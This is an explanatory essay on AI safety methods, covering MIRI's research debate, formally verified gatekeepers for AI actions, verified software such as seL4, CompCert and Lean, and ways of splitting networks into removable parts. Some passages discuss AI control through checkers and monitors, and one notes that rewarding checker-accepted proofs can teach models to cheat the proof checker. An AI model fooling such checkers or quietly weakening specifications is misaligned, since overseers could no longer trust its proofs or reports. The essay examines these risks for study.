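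Dewey thought there was about a 75% chance that other research was more promising, especially research on training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. His argument drew on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thought that such a system would not need a perfect grasp of human values. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed. A system that started out roughly right would ask questions and accept correction, and so improve. Dewey admitted that very little research had tested this idea. He still wanted MIRI's work to continue at about its existing size, because few others would do it and he might be wrong.

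Soares replied that he did not expect AGI code to be free of bugs or proved safe. He worried about early decisions that cause problems later, and compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text instead of storing its length. Programmers are still fixing the resulting security holes. He thought a serious flaw would most likely stop an AGI from working at all, and that misalignment might well be obvious. He feared that a team would see the problem but not know how to solve it in time. His view is less alarming about hidden faults than much of what Yudkowsky wrote, but just as pessimistic about repairs.

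Dewey was right that MIRI's formalisms would not describe the leading systems of the next decade, which learned from human writing and feedback. His hope for safety is harder to judge, because he wanted people to approve the steps of an AI's reasoning, while much of current training rewards the final output.

Behind this disagreement is a question that Richard Ngo called "realism about rationality": whether there is a precise theory of good reasoning to discover, as there is of motion, or only rough generalisations like those of psychology. *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, a 2020 essay whose title abbreviates "highly reliable agent design", separates three reasons for pursuing MIRI's research:

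- Even a rough theory would make researchers less confused about how AI systems reason, and so help them notice and fix faults.
- A precise theory would let engineers build an agent from the ground up that they understood.
- A precise theory would let them predict the behaviour of any agent, including a trained network that nobody understands.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that a rough theory can guide only work that is directly based on it. A theory of rational agents might inform machine learning, and machine learning might produce AGI, but the theory would then be two steps removed from the system it was supposed to make safe. He doubted that MIRI would ever have a theory precise enough to still apply. Not all supporters claimed such precision. Abram Demski, who worked on these problems at MIRI, wrote, "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world",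 but considered safety work fairly hopeless while researchers remained so confused.

Reducing confusion is the most believable of the three reasons and the hardest to test. A theory that predicts how any network will behave would be far more useful, but one commenter on the essay, who defended MIRI's research, did not expect anyone to have such a theory when AGI is first built. The essay also points out that the strongest claim for MIRI's agenda, that it matters more than any other technical work, holds only if direct attempts to make trained models safe are unpromising.

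MIRI changed direction several times. In 2018 it announced new lines of research, most of which it kept private, and in 2020 it reported that they had gone badly. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent foundations group left later that year. MIRI had concluded that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed before somebody built a superintelligence, but it had not come to favour trial and error.

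### Proving that an opaque system's actions are safe

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed an approach they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

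Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, and the water must never rise above 10 metres. Every minute the AI requests an amount *u* for the pump to add, between 0 and 0.5 metres. The town uses an amount *d*, which nobody knows in advance, between 0 and 0.3 metres. If *h* is the current level, the world model is

*h*(next) = *h* + *u* − *d*

and the specification is that *h* ≤ 10 at the end of every minute. A small program between the AI and the pump accepts a request only if *h* + *u* ≤ 10, and otherwise switches the pump off for that minute.

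| Level now | AI's request | Highest possible level a minute later | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 m | 0.5 m | 6.5 m | Accepts |
| 9.6 m | 0.4 m | 10.0 m | Accepts |
| 9.8 m | 0.4 m | 10.2 m | Switches the pump off |

The proof starts with the water at or below 10 metres and has two cases. If the checker accepts the request, the next level is *h* + *u* − *d*, which is at most *h* + *u*, and therefore at most 10. If it switches the pump off, the next level is *h* − *d*, which is no higher than the current level. So the water is still within the limit a minute later, and the same argument applies to every minute after that.

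As with the delivery robot's speed limit, the proof holds whatever is inside the AI, even if the AI is trying to flood the town. The arrangement so combines the two approaches, as people design the model, the specification and the checker in advance and improve the AI by trial and error. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's 2026 thesis for the British research programme she directs, describes similar systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and a proof about how all three behave together.

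A guarantee may also be only a limit on the probability of failure, and that limit can be high. If the tank's gauge can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres, the checker can allow for this by requiring *h* + 0.1 + *u* ≤ 10. But suppose the gauge is wrong by more than that once in a million readings. At one reading a minute, there are 525,600 readings in a year, so on this evidence alone the proof can only show that the chance of an overflow during the year is below about 53%.

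For a larger system, such as a power grid controlled by a neural network, engineers could not work through the cases by hand. Ammann's programme looks for certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For the tank, the function *b*(*h*) = *h* − 10 would work as a certificate. It is above zero only when the water is too high, so the checker only needs to confirm that no permitted step takes it from zero or below to above zero. For a power grid, an AI could search for a suitable function, and people would only have to trust the small program that checks the result.

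### When the model or the specification is wrong

Suppose the tank's inlet valve leaks and lets in 1 centimetre of water a minute even when the pump is off, and the world model does not include the leak. If the AI fills the tank to 10 metres and the town then uses no water for an hour at night, the level will reach 10.6 metres, even though the checker has followed its rule every time.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of rules, and that even with complete rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to prove much about an AI acting in the real world. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives biology as an extreme case. The speaker says the models some proposals need would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology,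 since scientists do not know what all human DNA does.

*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model must cover social and mental life as well as physical events. It also argues that the model must consist of conventional software or explicit symbols, because nobody has a workable theory for proving things about neural networks. These demands are very hard to meet together, because neural networks have learned far more about how people behave than anybody has managed to write down as rules.

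Language models might write the rules, but early evidence suggests that they often get them wrong. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested world models that language models had written for games and open-ended situations. Of 135 game models, 134 passed a mechanical check, but only 28 exactly matched a reference model made by people. The language models tended to add structure that the games didn't have and to leave out structure that the open-ended situations did have. The benchmark was small and counted some reasonable differences in detail as errors, so the language models may be more accurate than these results suggest. Even so, a proof assistant's approval is not enough, because a proof can be valid even when it is about a game the language model invented.

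Testing the world model's predictions would help, but Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone do not make a model safe to plan with. In the water tank, a model could predict almost every minute of the year correctly but be wrong about the one night when the valve leaks. Errors can also enter through what the system observes, what it remembers and how it scores its plans.

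Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have several answers. Engineers can use a range of possible worlds instead of a single model. If they allow for a leak of up to 2 centimetres a minute, their proof fails, because switching off the pump no longer stops the water from rising. The failure is useful because they learn, before anything goes wrong, that the tank needs an overflow pipe. They can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. Ammann wants monitors that compare what happens with what the model allows, and a rising level while the pump is off would set one off. Monitoring brings back correction as a second line of defence, which works if the engineers have time to respond.

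Supporters also point out that the record of formal methods dates from when people wrote the models and proofs by hand. AI is now much better at mathematics, and the growing threat from AI-assisted attackers gives people more reason to pay for proofs. This is a good reply to the objection that proofs will always be too slow, but it is weaker for biology, where scientists lack experimental knowledge that proofs cannot provide.

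Specifications cause problems even when the world model is right. Leaving the pump off for ever would satisfy the rule that the tank must never rise above 10 metres, but the town would run out of water. Engineers can add a rule that the level must never fall below 2 metres, but then switching the pump off is no longer always safe, and the checker needs a better backup. Nobody has a way to measure whether an AI that advises millions of people is misleading them, or a setting for it that is harmless in every case. Ammann accepts that specifications involve choices about acceptable risk, and her programme funds research on how the people affected should make those choices.

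Engineers can avoid the worst of this by using AI only for tasks whose dangers they can state precisely. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but thinks a company offering only verified tools would lose to one offering a general AI. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, would solve that problem with a law banning AGI that has no quantitative safety limits, as governments ban the sale of drugs that have none.

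He also describes a way to keep the benefits of training without the opaque network. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to extract the algorithm it had learned as Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. He calls this a toy example. Unlike most tasks people give language models, addition also has an exact specification.

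### The British programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has supported the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wrote its original thesis that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. He hoped successful demonstrations would help build agreement to let powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers" like the checker on the tank. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received money to work on applications. One interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains.

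Then general AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains why, shortly before applications closed, he cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. He now expected ordinary commercial models to soon have many of the abilities he wanted to pay for, and thought he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Ammann, who succeeded him, writes that the programme moved the £18 million to mathematical tools that any AI could use.

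The programme also dropped its planned second round of applications in the physical world. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the original plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this assumption proved wrong. A gatekeeper protects people only if powerful AI has to go through it. Ammann now considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and wants to make society more resilient instead.

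Most of the new applications are in computer security. ARIA has put £22 million into eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall as an early test. He expects a proof checker to be much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The programme still leaves room for trial and error. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's explanation of its call for projects, says that teams will work in eight-week sprints so they can keep adjusting their aims.

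These projects could make the world safer from AI-assisted attacks, and people would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proofs. But a proof that a firewall meets its specification does not show what the AI will do in its next task. The programme, which is due to end in 2027, has moved from guaranteeing the actions of powerful AI towards guaranteeing some of the software it produces. Ammann says it is an open question how much her approach depends on AI systems already being reliable and aligned, and whether anyone should assume that the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

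## What happened when ordinary software was specified and proved correct?

Ordinary programs are the best available test of the design-first approach, because developers can often specify exactly what a program must do before they write it. Several teams have proved that substantial programs meet such specifications, and other researchers have then searched those programs for faults.

### seL4, a kernel with a proof

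A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so one fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. A microkernel keeps this part small by moving as much as possible, including the software that controls devices, into ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first complete proof that a general-purpose kernel follows its specification.

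The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Its proof has 200,000 lines, about 23 for every line of C, and a program called Isabelle checks each step. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues expected a similar project could do its proof in six person-years.

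They described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification gives the effect of each request that a program can make to the kernel. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C program is what runs. The team then proved that each level *refines* the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the level above does not allow. Let *s* be a state of the detailed version, *σ* a state of the abstract one, and *R* the relation that holds when the two match. The proof has to show that

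if *R*(*s*, *σ*) and *s* → *s*′, then there is a *σ*′ such that *σ* → *σ*′ and *R*(*s*′, *σ*′)

Suppose the specification mentions a queue of waiting programs, and the C code stores the queue as a chain in which each entry points to the ones before and after it. The two match if they list the same programs in the same order. When the C code removes a program from the chain, the specification must allow the kernel to remove that program from the queue, and the chain and the queue must match afterwards. If they match at the start and every step preserves the match, they will match after every step.

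Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that must stay true as the kernel runs, such as the chain's backward links being correct. The team proved more than 150 of them, showing that every kernel operation preserves each one.

As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the seL4 kernel cannot crash, loop forever or let a malformed request subvert it. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 7,500 lines of C as verified.

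Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the kernel's code before the team began verifying it in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but a large share could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one, a chip returned 255 to signal that nothing needed attention, but the code checked for zero. Many simple faults had therefore survived ordinary use, though the comparison somewhat overstates the proof's advantage because the students were using the kernel rather than hunting for bugs.

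The team later removed one of the largest assumptions, that the compiler works correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a further proof that the machine code does what the C code requires. Users still have to trust the processor, and processors have bugs too. *VSpector* (2026) compared two processors built to the open RISC-V standard with their written specifications and found 73 bugs, 42 of them new. Six of the new bugs made a processor accept an instruction it should have rejected.

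### CompCert and a million random programs

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool they had built, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011).

Csmith generates a random C program that has only one correct result. Testers compile it with several compilers, run each compiled version and compare the answers. If one compiler's answer differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong, so the testers don't need to know the right answer beforehand. This works only if compilers rarely make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, but Knight and Leveson did find shared failures among their 27 versions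 of one program.

Over three years, researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. Six of CompCert's wrong translations came from its unproved front end, which reads the source code. In one case, CompCert mistranslated a test of whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, so the test came out false. Two more faults came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an invalid instruction, although the next program in the chain rejected it.

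Yang and colleagues tested the CompCert compiler for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations in its middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. They had found such faults in every other compiler they tested.

This is impressive evidence for proof, but Csmith's programs contained no text strings, recursion or fractional numbers, so the tests covered only part of the language. Ordinary repair also worked well. Yang and colleagues ran a million programs through several versions of GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers without proofs, and both became at least a thousand times less likely to crash across those versions. In 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, reported running a million tests on LLVM overnight without a crash or a wrong translation. By then LLVM may have had few faults left of the kinds Csmith can trigger, but the number of other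 faults was unknown. CompCert's proof has the advantage of not depending on which programs a tester thinks of generating.

### Faults at the edge of a proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for the same pattern in distributed systems, a harder kind of software. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree on their records even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. The researchers spent more than eight months studying three research systems with proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

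None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. Protocols are notoriously difficult to program, and the researchers found many protocol bugs in mature systems without proofs. Eleven of the 16 were in or around the "shim layer", which connects the proved code to the network and the operating system. Verdi's server, for example, crashed when a user's request arrived in two pieces, because the shim was written for requests that always arrive in one. Chapar's developers assumed a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them.

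Three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build program read a line reporting no errors and stopped before the next line, which reported that the prover had crashed. It would then accept any program as verified, including one that asserted something false.

The last two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet contained code to prevent it from carrying out a repeated request twice, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed.

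One of Verdi's crashes shows that a proof can leave out part of a single function's behavior. Verdi's tools had generated the function from proved code. The proof covered the function's answers but not its memory use, and the function ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

For users, the unproved edge can decide how reliable the whole system is. Suppose a program's core has a 20% chance of containing a serious fault and its connecting code has an independent 10% chance. The chance of at least one serious fault is

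1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%

A proof that rules out faults in the core lowers this to 10%. More work on the core cannot lower it further, so the developers should turn to the connecting code, or shim. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests aimed at the edges of the core, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components.

Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the comparison with unproved systems was unfair. He wanted to know which method produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The objection is reasonable, since a team that spent 20 person-years testing a small kernel would also find many bugs. No study here answers his question.

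### Parts, tests and proofs in the same project

These projects are hard to count as evidence for only one side, because their developers also relied on separate parts and on testing. The seL4 proof allows programs outside the kernel to behave in any way, even maliciously. Engineers can therefore replace a device driver without touching the kernel's proof, much as they could replace the AI behind the water tank's checker. The seL4 team tested a prototype of its design on a simulator before writing the final version, and used ordinary tests for some of the hardware operations that the proof left out. CompCert's developer extended the proof to more of the front end partly in response to the bugs that Csmith found there.

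Klein and colleagues also recorded how much proof they had to redo when they changed the kernel. They added one self-contained request in a day and repaired the proof in less than a week. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to prove again, because it broke facts that the rest of the proof relied on. Simon's point about nearly decomposable systems applies to proofs too, since a change needs little new proof when its effects stay local. An AI that modified itself a billion times would need nearly all its changes to require that little proof.

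### Cheaper proofs since 2025

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says verified software is rare because writing proofs by hand takes so much work. Earlier AI helped only a little. The paper reports that a 2020 system proved 19.4% of 501 theorems from CompCert, and a 2024 system based on language models proved 48.3% of a smaller set of 118.

By 2026 AI could write long proofs with little help. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, proved part of a compiler correct. Researchers gave it a template and general guidance and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the formal proof. In October 2026 *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) introduced CoCo-Prover, which decides which unproved statements to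 work on and how much to spend on each. It had the best results on all five benchmarks in the study, two of which cover whole code repositories, and solved every problem on two of the five. It cost up to 30.9% less than the strongest rival.

A whole kernel would still be expensive. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) counts about 70,000 separate statements to prove in seL4, or 140,000 including those from earlier versions. At $12.60 each, the average that one AI prover reported on benchmarks, the bill would be

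70,000 × $12.60 ≈ $0.9 million, or 140,000 × $12.60 ≈ $1.8 million

The human team spent 11 person-years on the parts of the proof specific to seL4. If a person-year costs $150,000, that is $1.65 million, which is in the same range as the AI estimate. The AI estimate also assumes that the AI could prove every statement at the average price. But few people can do this work, and they need years of specialist training that the AI would not need.

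AI can also use specifications to find bugs without producing a checked proof. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes a specification for each piece of a program and reasons about whether the code meets it. The system found 339 bugs in one compiler, compared with 57 found by asking language models directly whether the code met its specifications.

### New searches for faults in proved programs

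AI has made it easier to search for faults in verified software too. Between February and April 2026 Kim Morrison, a developer of the proof language Lean, built a file-compression library called lean-zip with Claude Code. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the work took about 660 AI sessions. Its main theorem is that, for any file *x* under a size limit,

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*

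*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a test in which its author removed the theorems from a library's code and had a Claude agent attack it. The agent ran the library on more than 105 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on. It also found that a 156-byte file with a vastly overstated data size could crash the library's archive reader, for which nobody had written a proof.

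Two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, led to a bitter dispute about where the verified code ended. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reported thirteen vulnerabilities in them. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those had caused decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal's encryption. The developer, Cryspen, which Kobeissi calls CE Labs, replied that nobody had found a bug in the *verified* code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, rejected this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026).

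Part of the difficulty is that the proof tool translates the program into another language and checks the translation. Kobeissi (2026) argues in *Verification Facade* that the translation can change the program's meaning in ways that matter for security. When that happens, a correct proof describes a slightly different program. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges several bugs over nine years in HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code.

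| Software | Faults in the proved part | Faults elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | No wrong translations in the middle stages | 6 in the front end, 2 from the processor model, and a few crashes |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | None in the protocols | 11 in or around the connecting code, 3 in tools, 2 in specifications |
| lean-zip | No memory errors | 1 in Lean's runtime, 1 in the archive reader |
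| libcrux and hpke-rs | Disputed | At least 9 in unverified code |

### When the proof checker is wrong

Every Lean proof depends on a small program, the kernel, that checks each step. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Brossard (2026) explains in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that the fault that allowed this also let a malicious program obtain a proof of any false statement, including 0 = 1. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted by the commenter skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar had AI assistance and the developers issued a fix an hour after receiving the report.

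A second, independently written checker had also accepted the false proof. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), this checker had a different bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Independent checkers protect well against honest mistakes, which are unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs, but less well against someone who looks for a bug in each checker.

Only a week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In September Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a false proof that bypassed the kernel. The proof used a text operation that gave different results in Lean's logic and in its compiled code. A careful reader could have caught this one, because Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that it relied on the compiler.

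Brossard quotes Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, as saying of the July fault, "This is going to keep happening." Developers often train AI by rewarding it for proofs that a checker accepts, which also rewards any trick that fools the checker. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a bet on whether models will learn such tricks. One bettor expects them to, because this kind of training "consistently produces models that cheat."

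Dalrymple may still be right to expect that a proof checker would be harder to cheat than a set of tests. Checkers are small, developers repaired these faults quickly, and anyone can run old proofs through the corrected version. But rechecking comes too late if a gatekeeper has already accepted a false proof and let a powerful AI act.

### Why the specification still needs people

Lean-zip's main theorem, that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, would also be true of a library that returned every file unchanged and so made none of them smaller. An AI asked only to prove the theorem could have finished in a few minutes by writing such a library. Lean-zip has other theorems, and Lean reports that lean-zip passed the original library's tests, so nobody had to rely on this theorem alone.

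A faster prover makes it easier to check a program against its specification. It can't check the specification against what people want unless somebody writes that down too, and that document may also be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say their proof only shows that the kernel has the same bugs as its specification. They answer that the specification is a third of the length of the C code and uses simpler ideas, so people can check it more easily.

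The effort spent on that checking matters more as proofs take less work. Seventeen years ago, the abstract specification of seL4 took four person-months, about 3% of the 11 person-years spent on proof specific to the kernel. If AI reduced the proof work by a factor of a hundred, it would take the equivalent of about six person-weeks, and the specification would be three quarters of the combined work.

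Writing the proof also helped people correct the specification. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and roughly half of these changes dealt with bugs in the algorithms or the design. People found these bugs by working out why a proof had failed. An AI that writes the proofs needs to report such failures instead of quietly adjusting the specification until the proof succeeds.

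People may make the same adjustment themselves. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that an organisation close to a release may weaken a specification that its code fails to meet, and that this can pass for sound engineering judgement. It recommends reviewing every change to a specification as carefully as a change to the code. If designers trust the wrong part of a system and write that trust into the specification, a prover will check the code against their mistake. Even so, writing the specification forces them to state whom and what they trust earlier than they otherwise would.

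Proofs that take little effort can help here if developers use them to test the specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that deliberately damages a program and then tries to verify it again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification probably lacks a requirement. For one IronFleet function, the tool needed about 8,000 attempts on average to rediscover the missing rule about repeated requests, so the effort each attempt takes matters. Somebody still has to inspect the damaged program and decide whether its behavior is acceptable.

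## Can today's trained models be divided into separate parts?

Programmers write an ordinary program as separate functions, so engineers can damage, test or replace one of them. Neural networks aren't written that way, so some researchers look for parts that form on their own during training, and others change the training to produce parts they can remove or read.

### Why training mixes functions together

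Each training step can change every weight in the network, so training on a page about chemistry changes many of the same weights as training on a page about football. The training rule doesn't reward keeping the two subjects separate, and sharing weights often helps because both pages use the same grammar.

Networks also store several ideas in the same units. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe how a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which researchers call superposition. A simplified example has two neurons and three concepts, only one of which comes up at a time. The network can space the three evenly around a circle:

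| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains | 1 | 0 |
| Tulips | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The rest of the network can distinguish all three concepts, but neither neuron represents only one of them. If an engineer switches off neuron 2 to remove tulips, tulips and taxes both become (−0.5, 0), and the network can no longer distinguish them. If the engineer switches off neuron 1 instead, the signal for trains disappears and the other two become weaker.

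Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) point out in *EMO* that developers of a one-piece model cannot isolate or update a single ability without retraining and redeploying the whole system.

### What the experts in a mixture of experts do

Some models do have parts that look separate. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses between them. The model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer with experts, the router scores all of them for the current token and uses only the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

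*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ × *E*ᵢ(*x*)

where *x* is the network's current representation of the token, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for experts it did not choose. The models that Wang and colleagues trained have 128 experts in each such layer and use eight of them for any one token. They have 14 billion parameters in all, but only about 1 billion are active at a time. Developers mostly use this design because it makes a large model cheaper to run.

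An "expert" in a mixture-of-experts model need not specialise in a subject such as chemistry or law. The router chooses again for every token, and training usually includes a penalty for using some experts much more than others, so the words of a single chemistry page can end up spread over most of the experts. Wang and colleagues took a standard model and kept only the quarter of its experts that seemed most useful for a given subject, such as maths or history. Scores on that subject fell by about 10 percentage points, and by about 15 when they kept only an eighth.

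Researchers disagree about what the experts do instead. Wang and colleagues found that experts in a standard model specialise in simple patterns such as prepositions and punctuation. Herbst and colleagues found that experts perform narrow tasks. One closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, another helped to complete chemical names, and a third responded to Iranian provinces, counties and districts. A few had a broader focus that was closer to a subject, including one for patents and legal documents. To identify these tasks, Herbst and colleagues had a language model label hundreds of experts based on the passages where each had its largest effect. They then tested whether a language model could use each label to pick out new passages in which that expert was active, and it did this well for most experts.

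An engineer might therefore know which expert to examine when a model closes LaTeX brackets badly, but probably won't find one expert that produces dangerous medical advice. Herbst and colleagues also warn that a short label can hide interactions between experts, and recommend checking labels with further tests, such as removing the expert.

Wang and colleagues produced more useful groups by changing one rule during training. The router picks a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Since most documents cover one subject, groups for subjects such as maths and code form without anyone labelling the data. The new model lost only about 1 point when the researchers kept a quarter of its experts, and about 3 when they kept an eighth.

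This result shows that the chosen experts can do a job without the others. But a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs the remaining experts to lack that ability. For example, a group of experts that answers history questions well may also answer many chemistry questions correctly.

### Parts trained on separate data

A surer way to keep something out of a part is to never train that part on it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *FlexOlmo*, a project led by the Allen Institute for AI. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public web text, then trained seven more experts on separate collections of news, creative writing, computer code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. They trained each new expert alongside a frozen copy of the public model, updating only the new expert and its own entry in the router. Seven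 organisations could each train an expert this way without showing one another their data.

The combined model has 37 billion parameters. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model, and its maths score rose from 8.2 to 48.5. Most of the experts were poor general models alone. They work together because each was trained to work with the same fixed model. In a smaller version with four experts, leaving out this training lowered the average from 46.7 to 38.8.

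The separation also lowers performance. An ordinary mixture of experts, trained on all four collections at once with about twice the computation, scored 51.5, while the best four-expert version scored 47.8. With equal computation, the ordinary model was trained on only half the data and scored 46.3.

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and stayed about as good at unrelated tasks. No other weights had learned from the news collection, so removing the expert was guaranteed to remove that collection's influence completely. This guarantee does not apply to abilities. Most of the ability to write news was already in the public model, which scored 76.0 without the news expert, compared with 80.7 for the full combination.

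Every expert also depends on the public model's attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. A fault in those layers affects the whole system, and replacing an expert does not fix it. If developers retrained the public model, they would probably have to retrain the experts too, since each one was trained to work with the old version.

### Removing biology from a network

Researchers can also train one network on all the data while controlling which weights each example can change. *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, introduced this method. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a stricter version and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia.

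Before training, they reserved a small part of each layer for biology: one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in its other main block. Wikipedia's own classifier identified the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. The researchers then trained the model in three ways:

- On biology articles, the model used all its weights to predict the text, but only the reserved weights could change.
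- On a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- On the remaining articles, they trained all the weights normally.

The basic training rule needs only one extra factor:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × *m* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *m* is 0 for unreserved weights when the model is training on a biology article and 1 otherwise. After training, the researchers removed the model's knowledge of biology by setting all the reserved weights to zero.

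They tested the removal by measuring how well the model predicted unseen biology articles. It did worse than a model trained without biology articles, and even did worse than one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. Its general knowledge declined slightly, as if it had received 5% to 6% less training. It still had more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the model trained without those subjects.

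A model can predict biology badly and still contain most of what it learned, so Shilov and colleagues also measured how much retraining their model needed to recover the subject. They compared it with a model treated with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after ordinary training. The RMU model recovered its biology after 50 training steps, or 13 million tokens of biology text. Their model, with its zeroed weights, needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, the same as the model trained without biology and its neighbouring subjects. Zeroing the weights had therefore removed most of the knowledge rather than hiding it. But anyone with the weights and enough biology text can train the knowledge back in, and a user may be able to supply missing facts in a question.

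The method's main advantage over leaving articles out is that it works better when some labels are wrong. For example, a classifier might label a biography of Darwin as history even though it contains biology. Once training on the labelled articles has made the reserved weights good at biology, training on other passages about biology mostly changes those weights too. Cloud and colleagues called this effect absorption.

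Shilov and colleagues measured it in a smaller model that learned from stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Simply deleting the labelled Spanish would have left the model to learn from all 144 million remaining tokens. The leak also shrank as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. All these models are tiny by current standards, and the tests measured prediction rather than the ability to help someone do harm.

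### Several removable subjects

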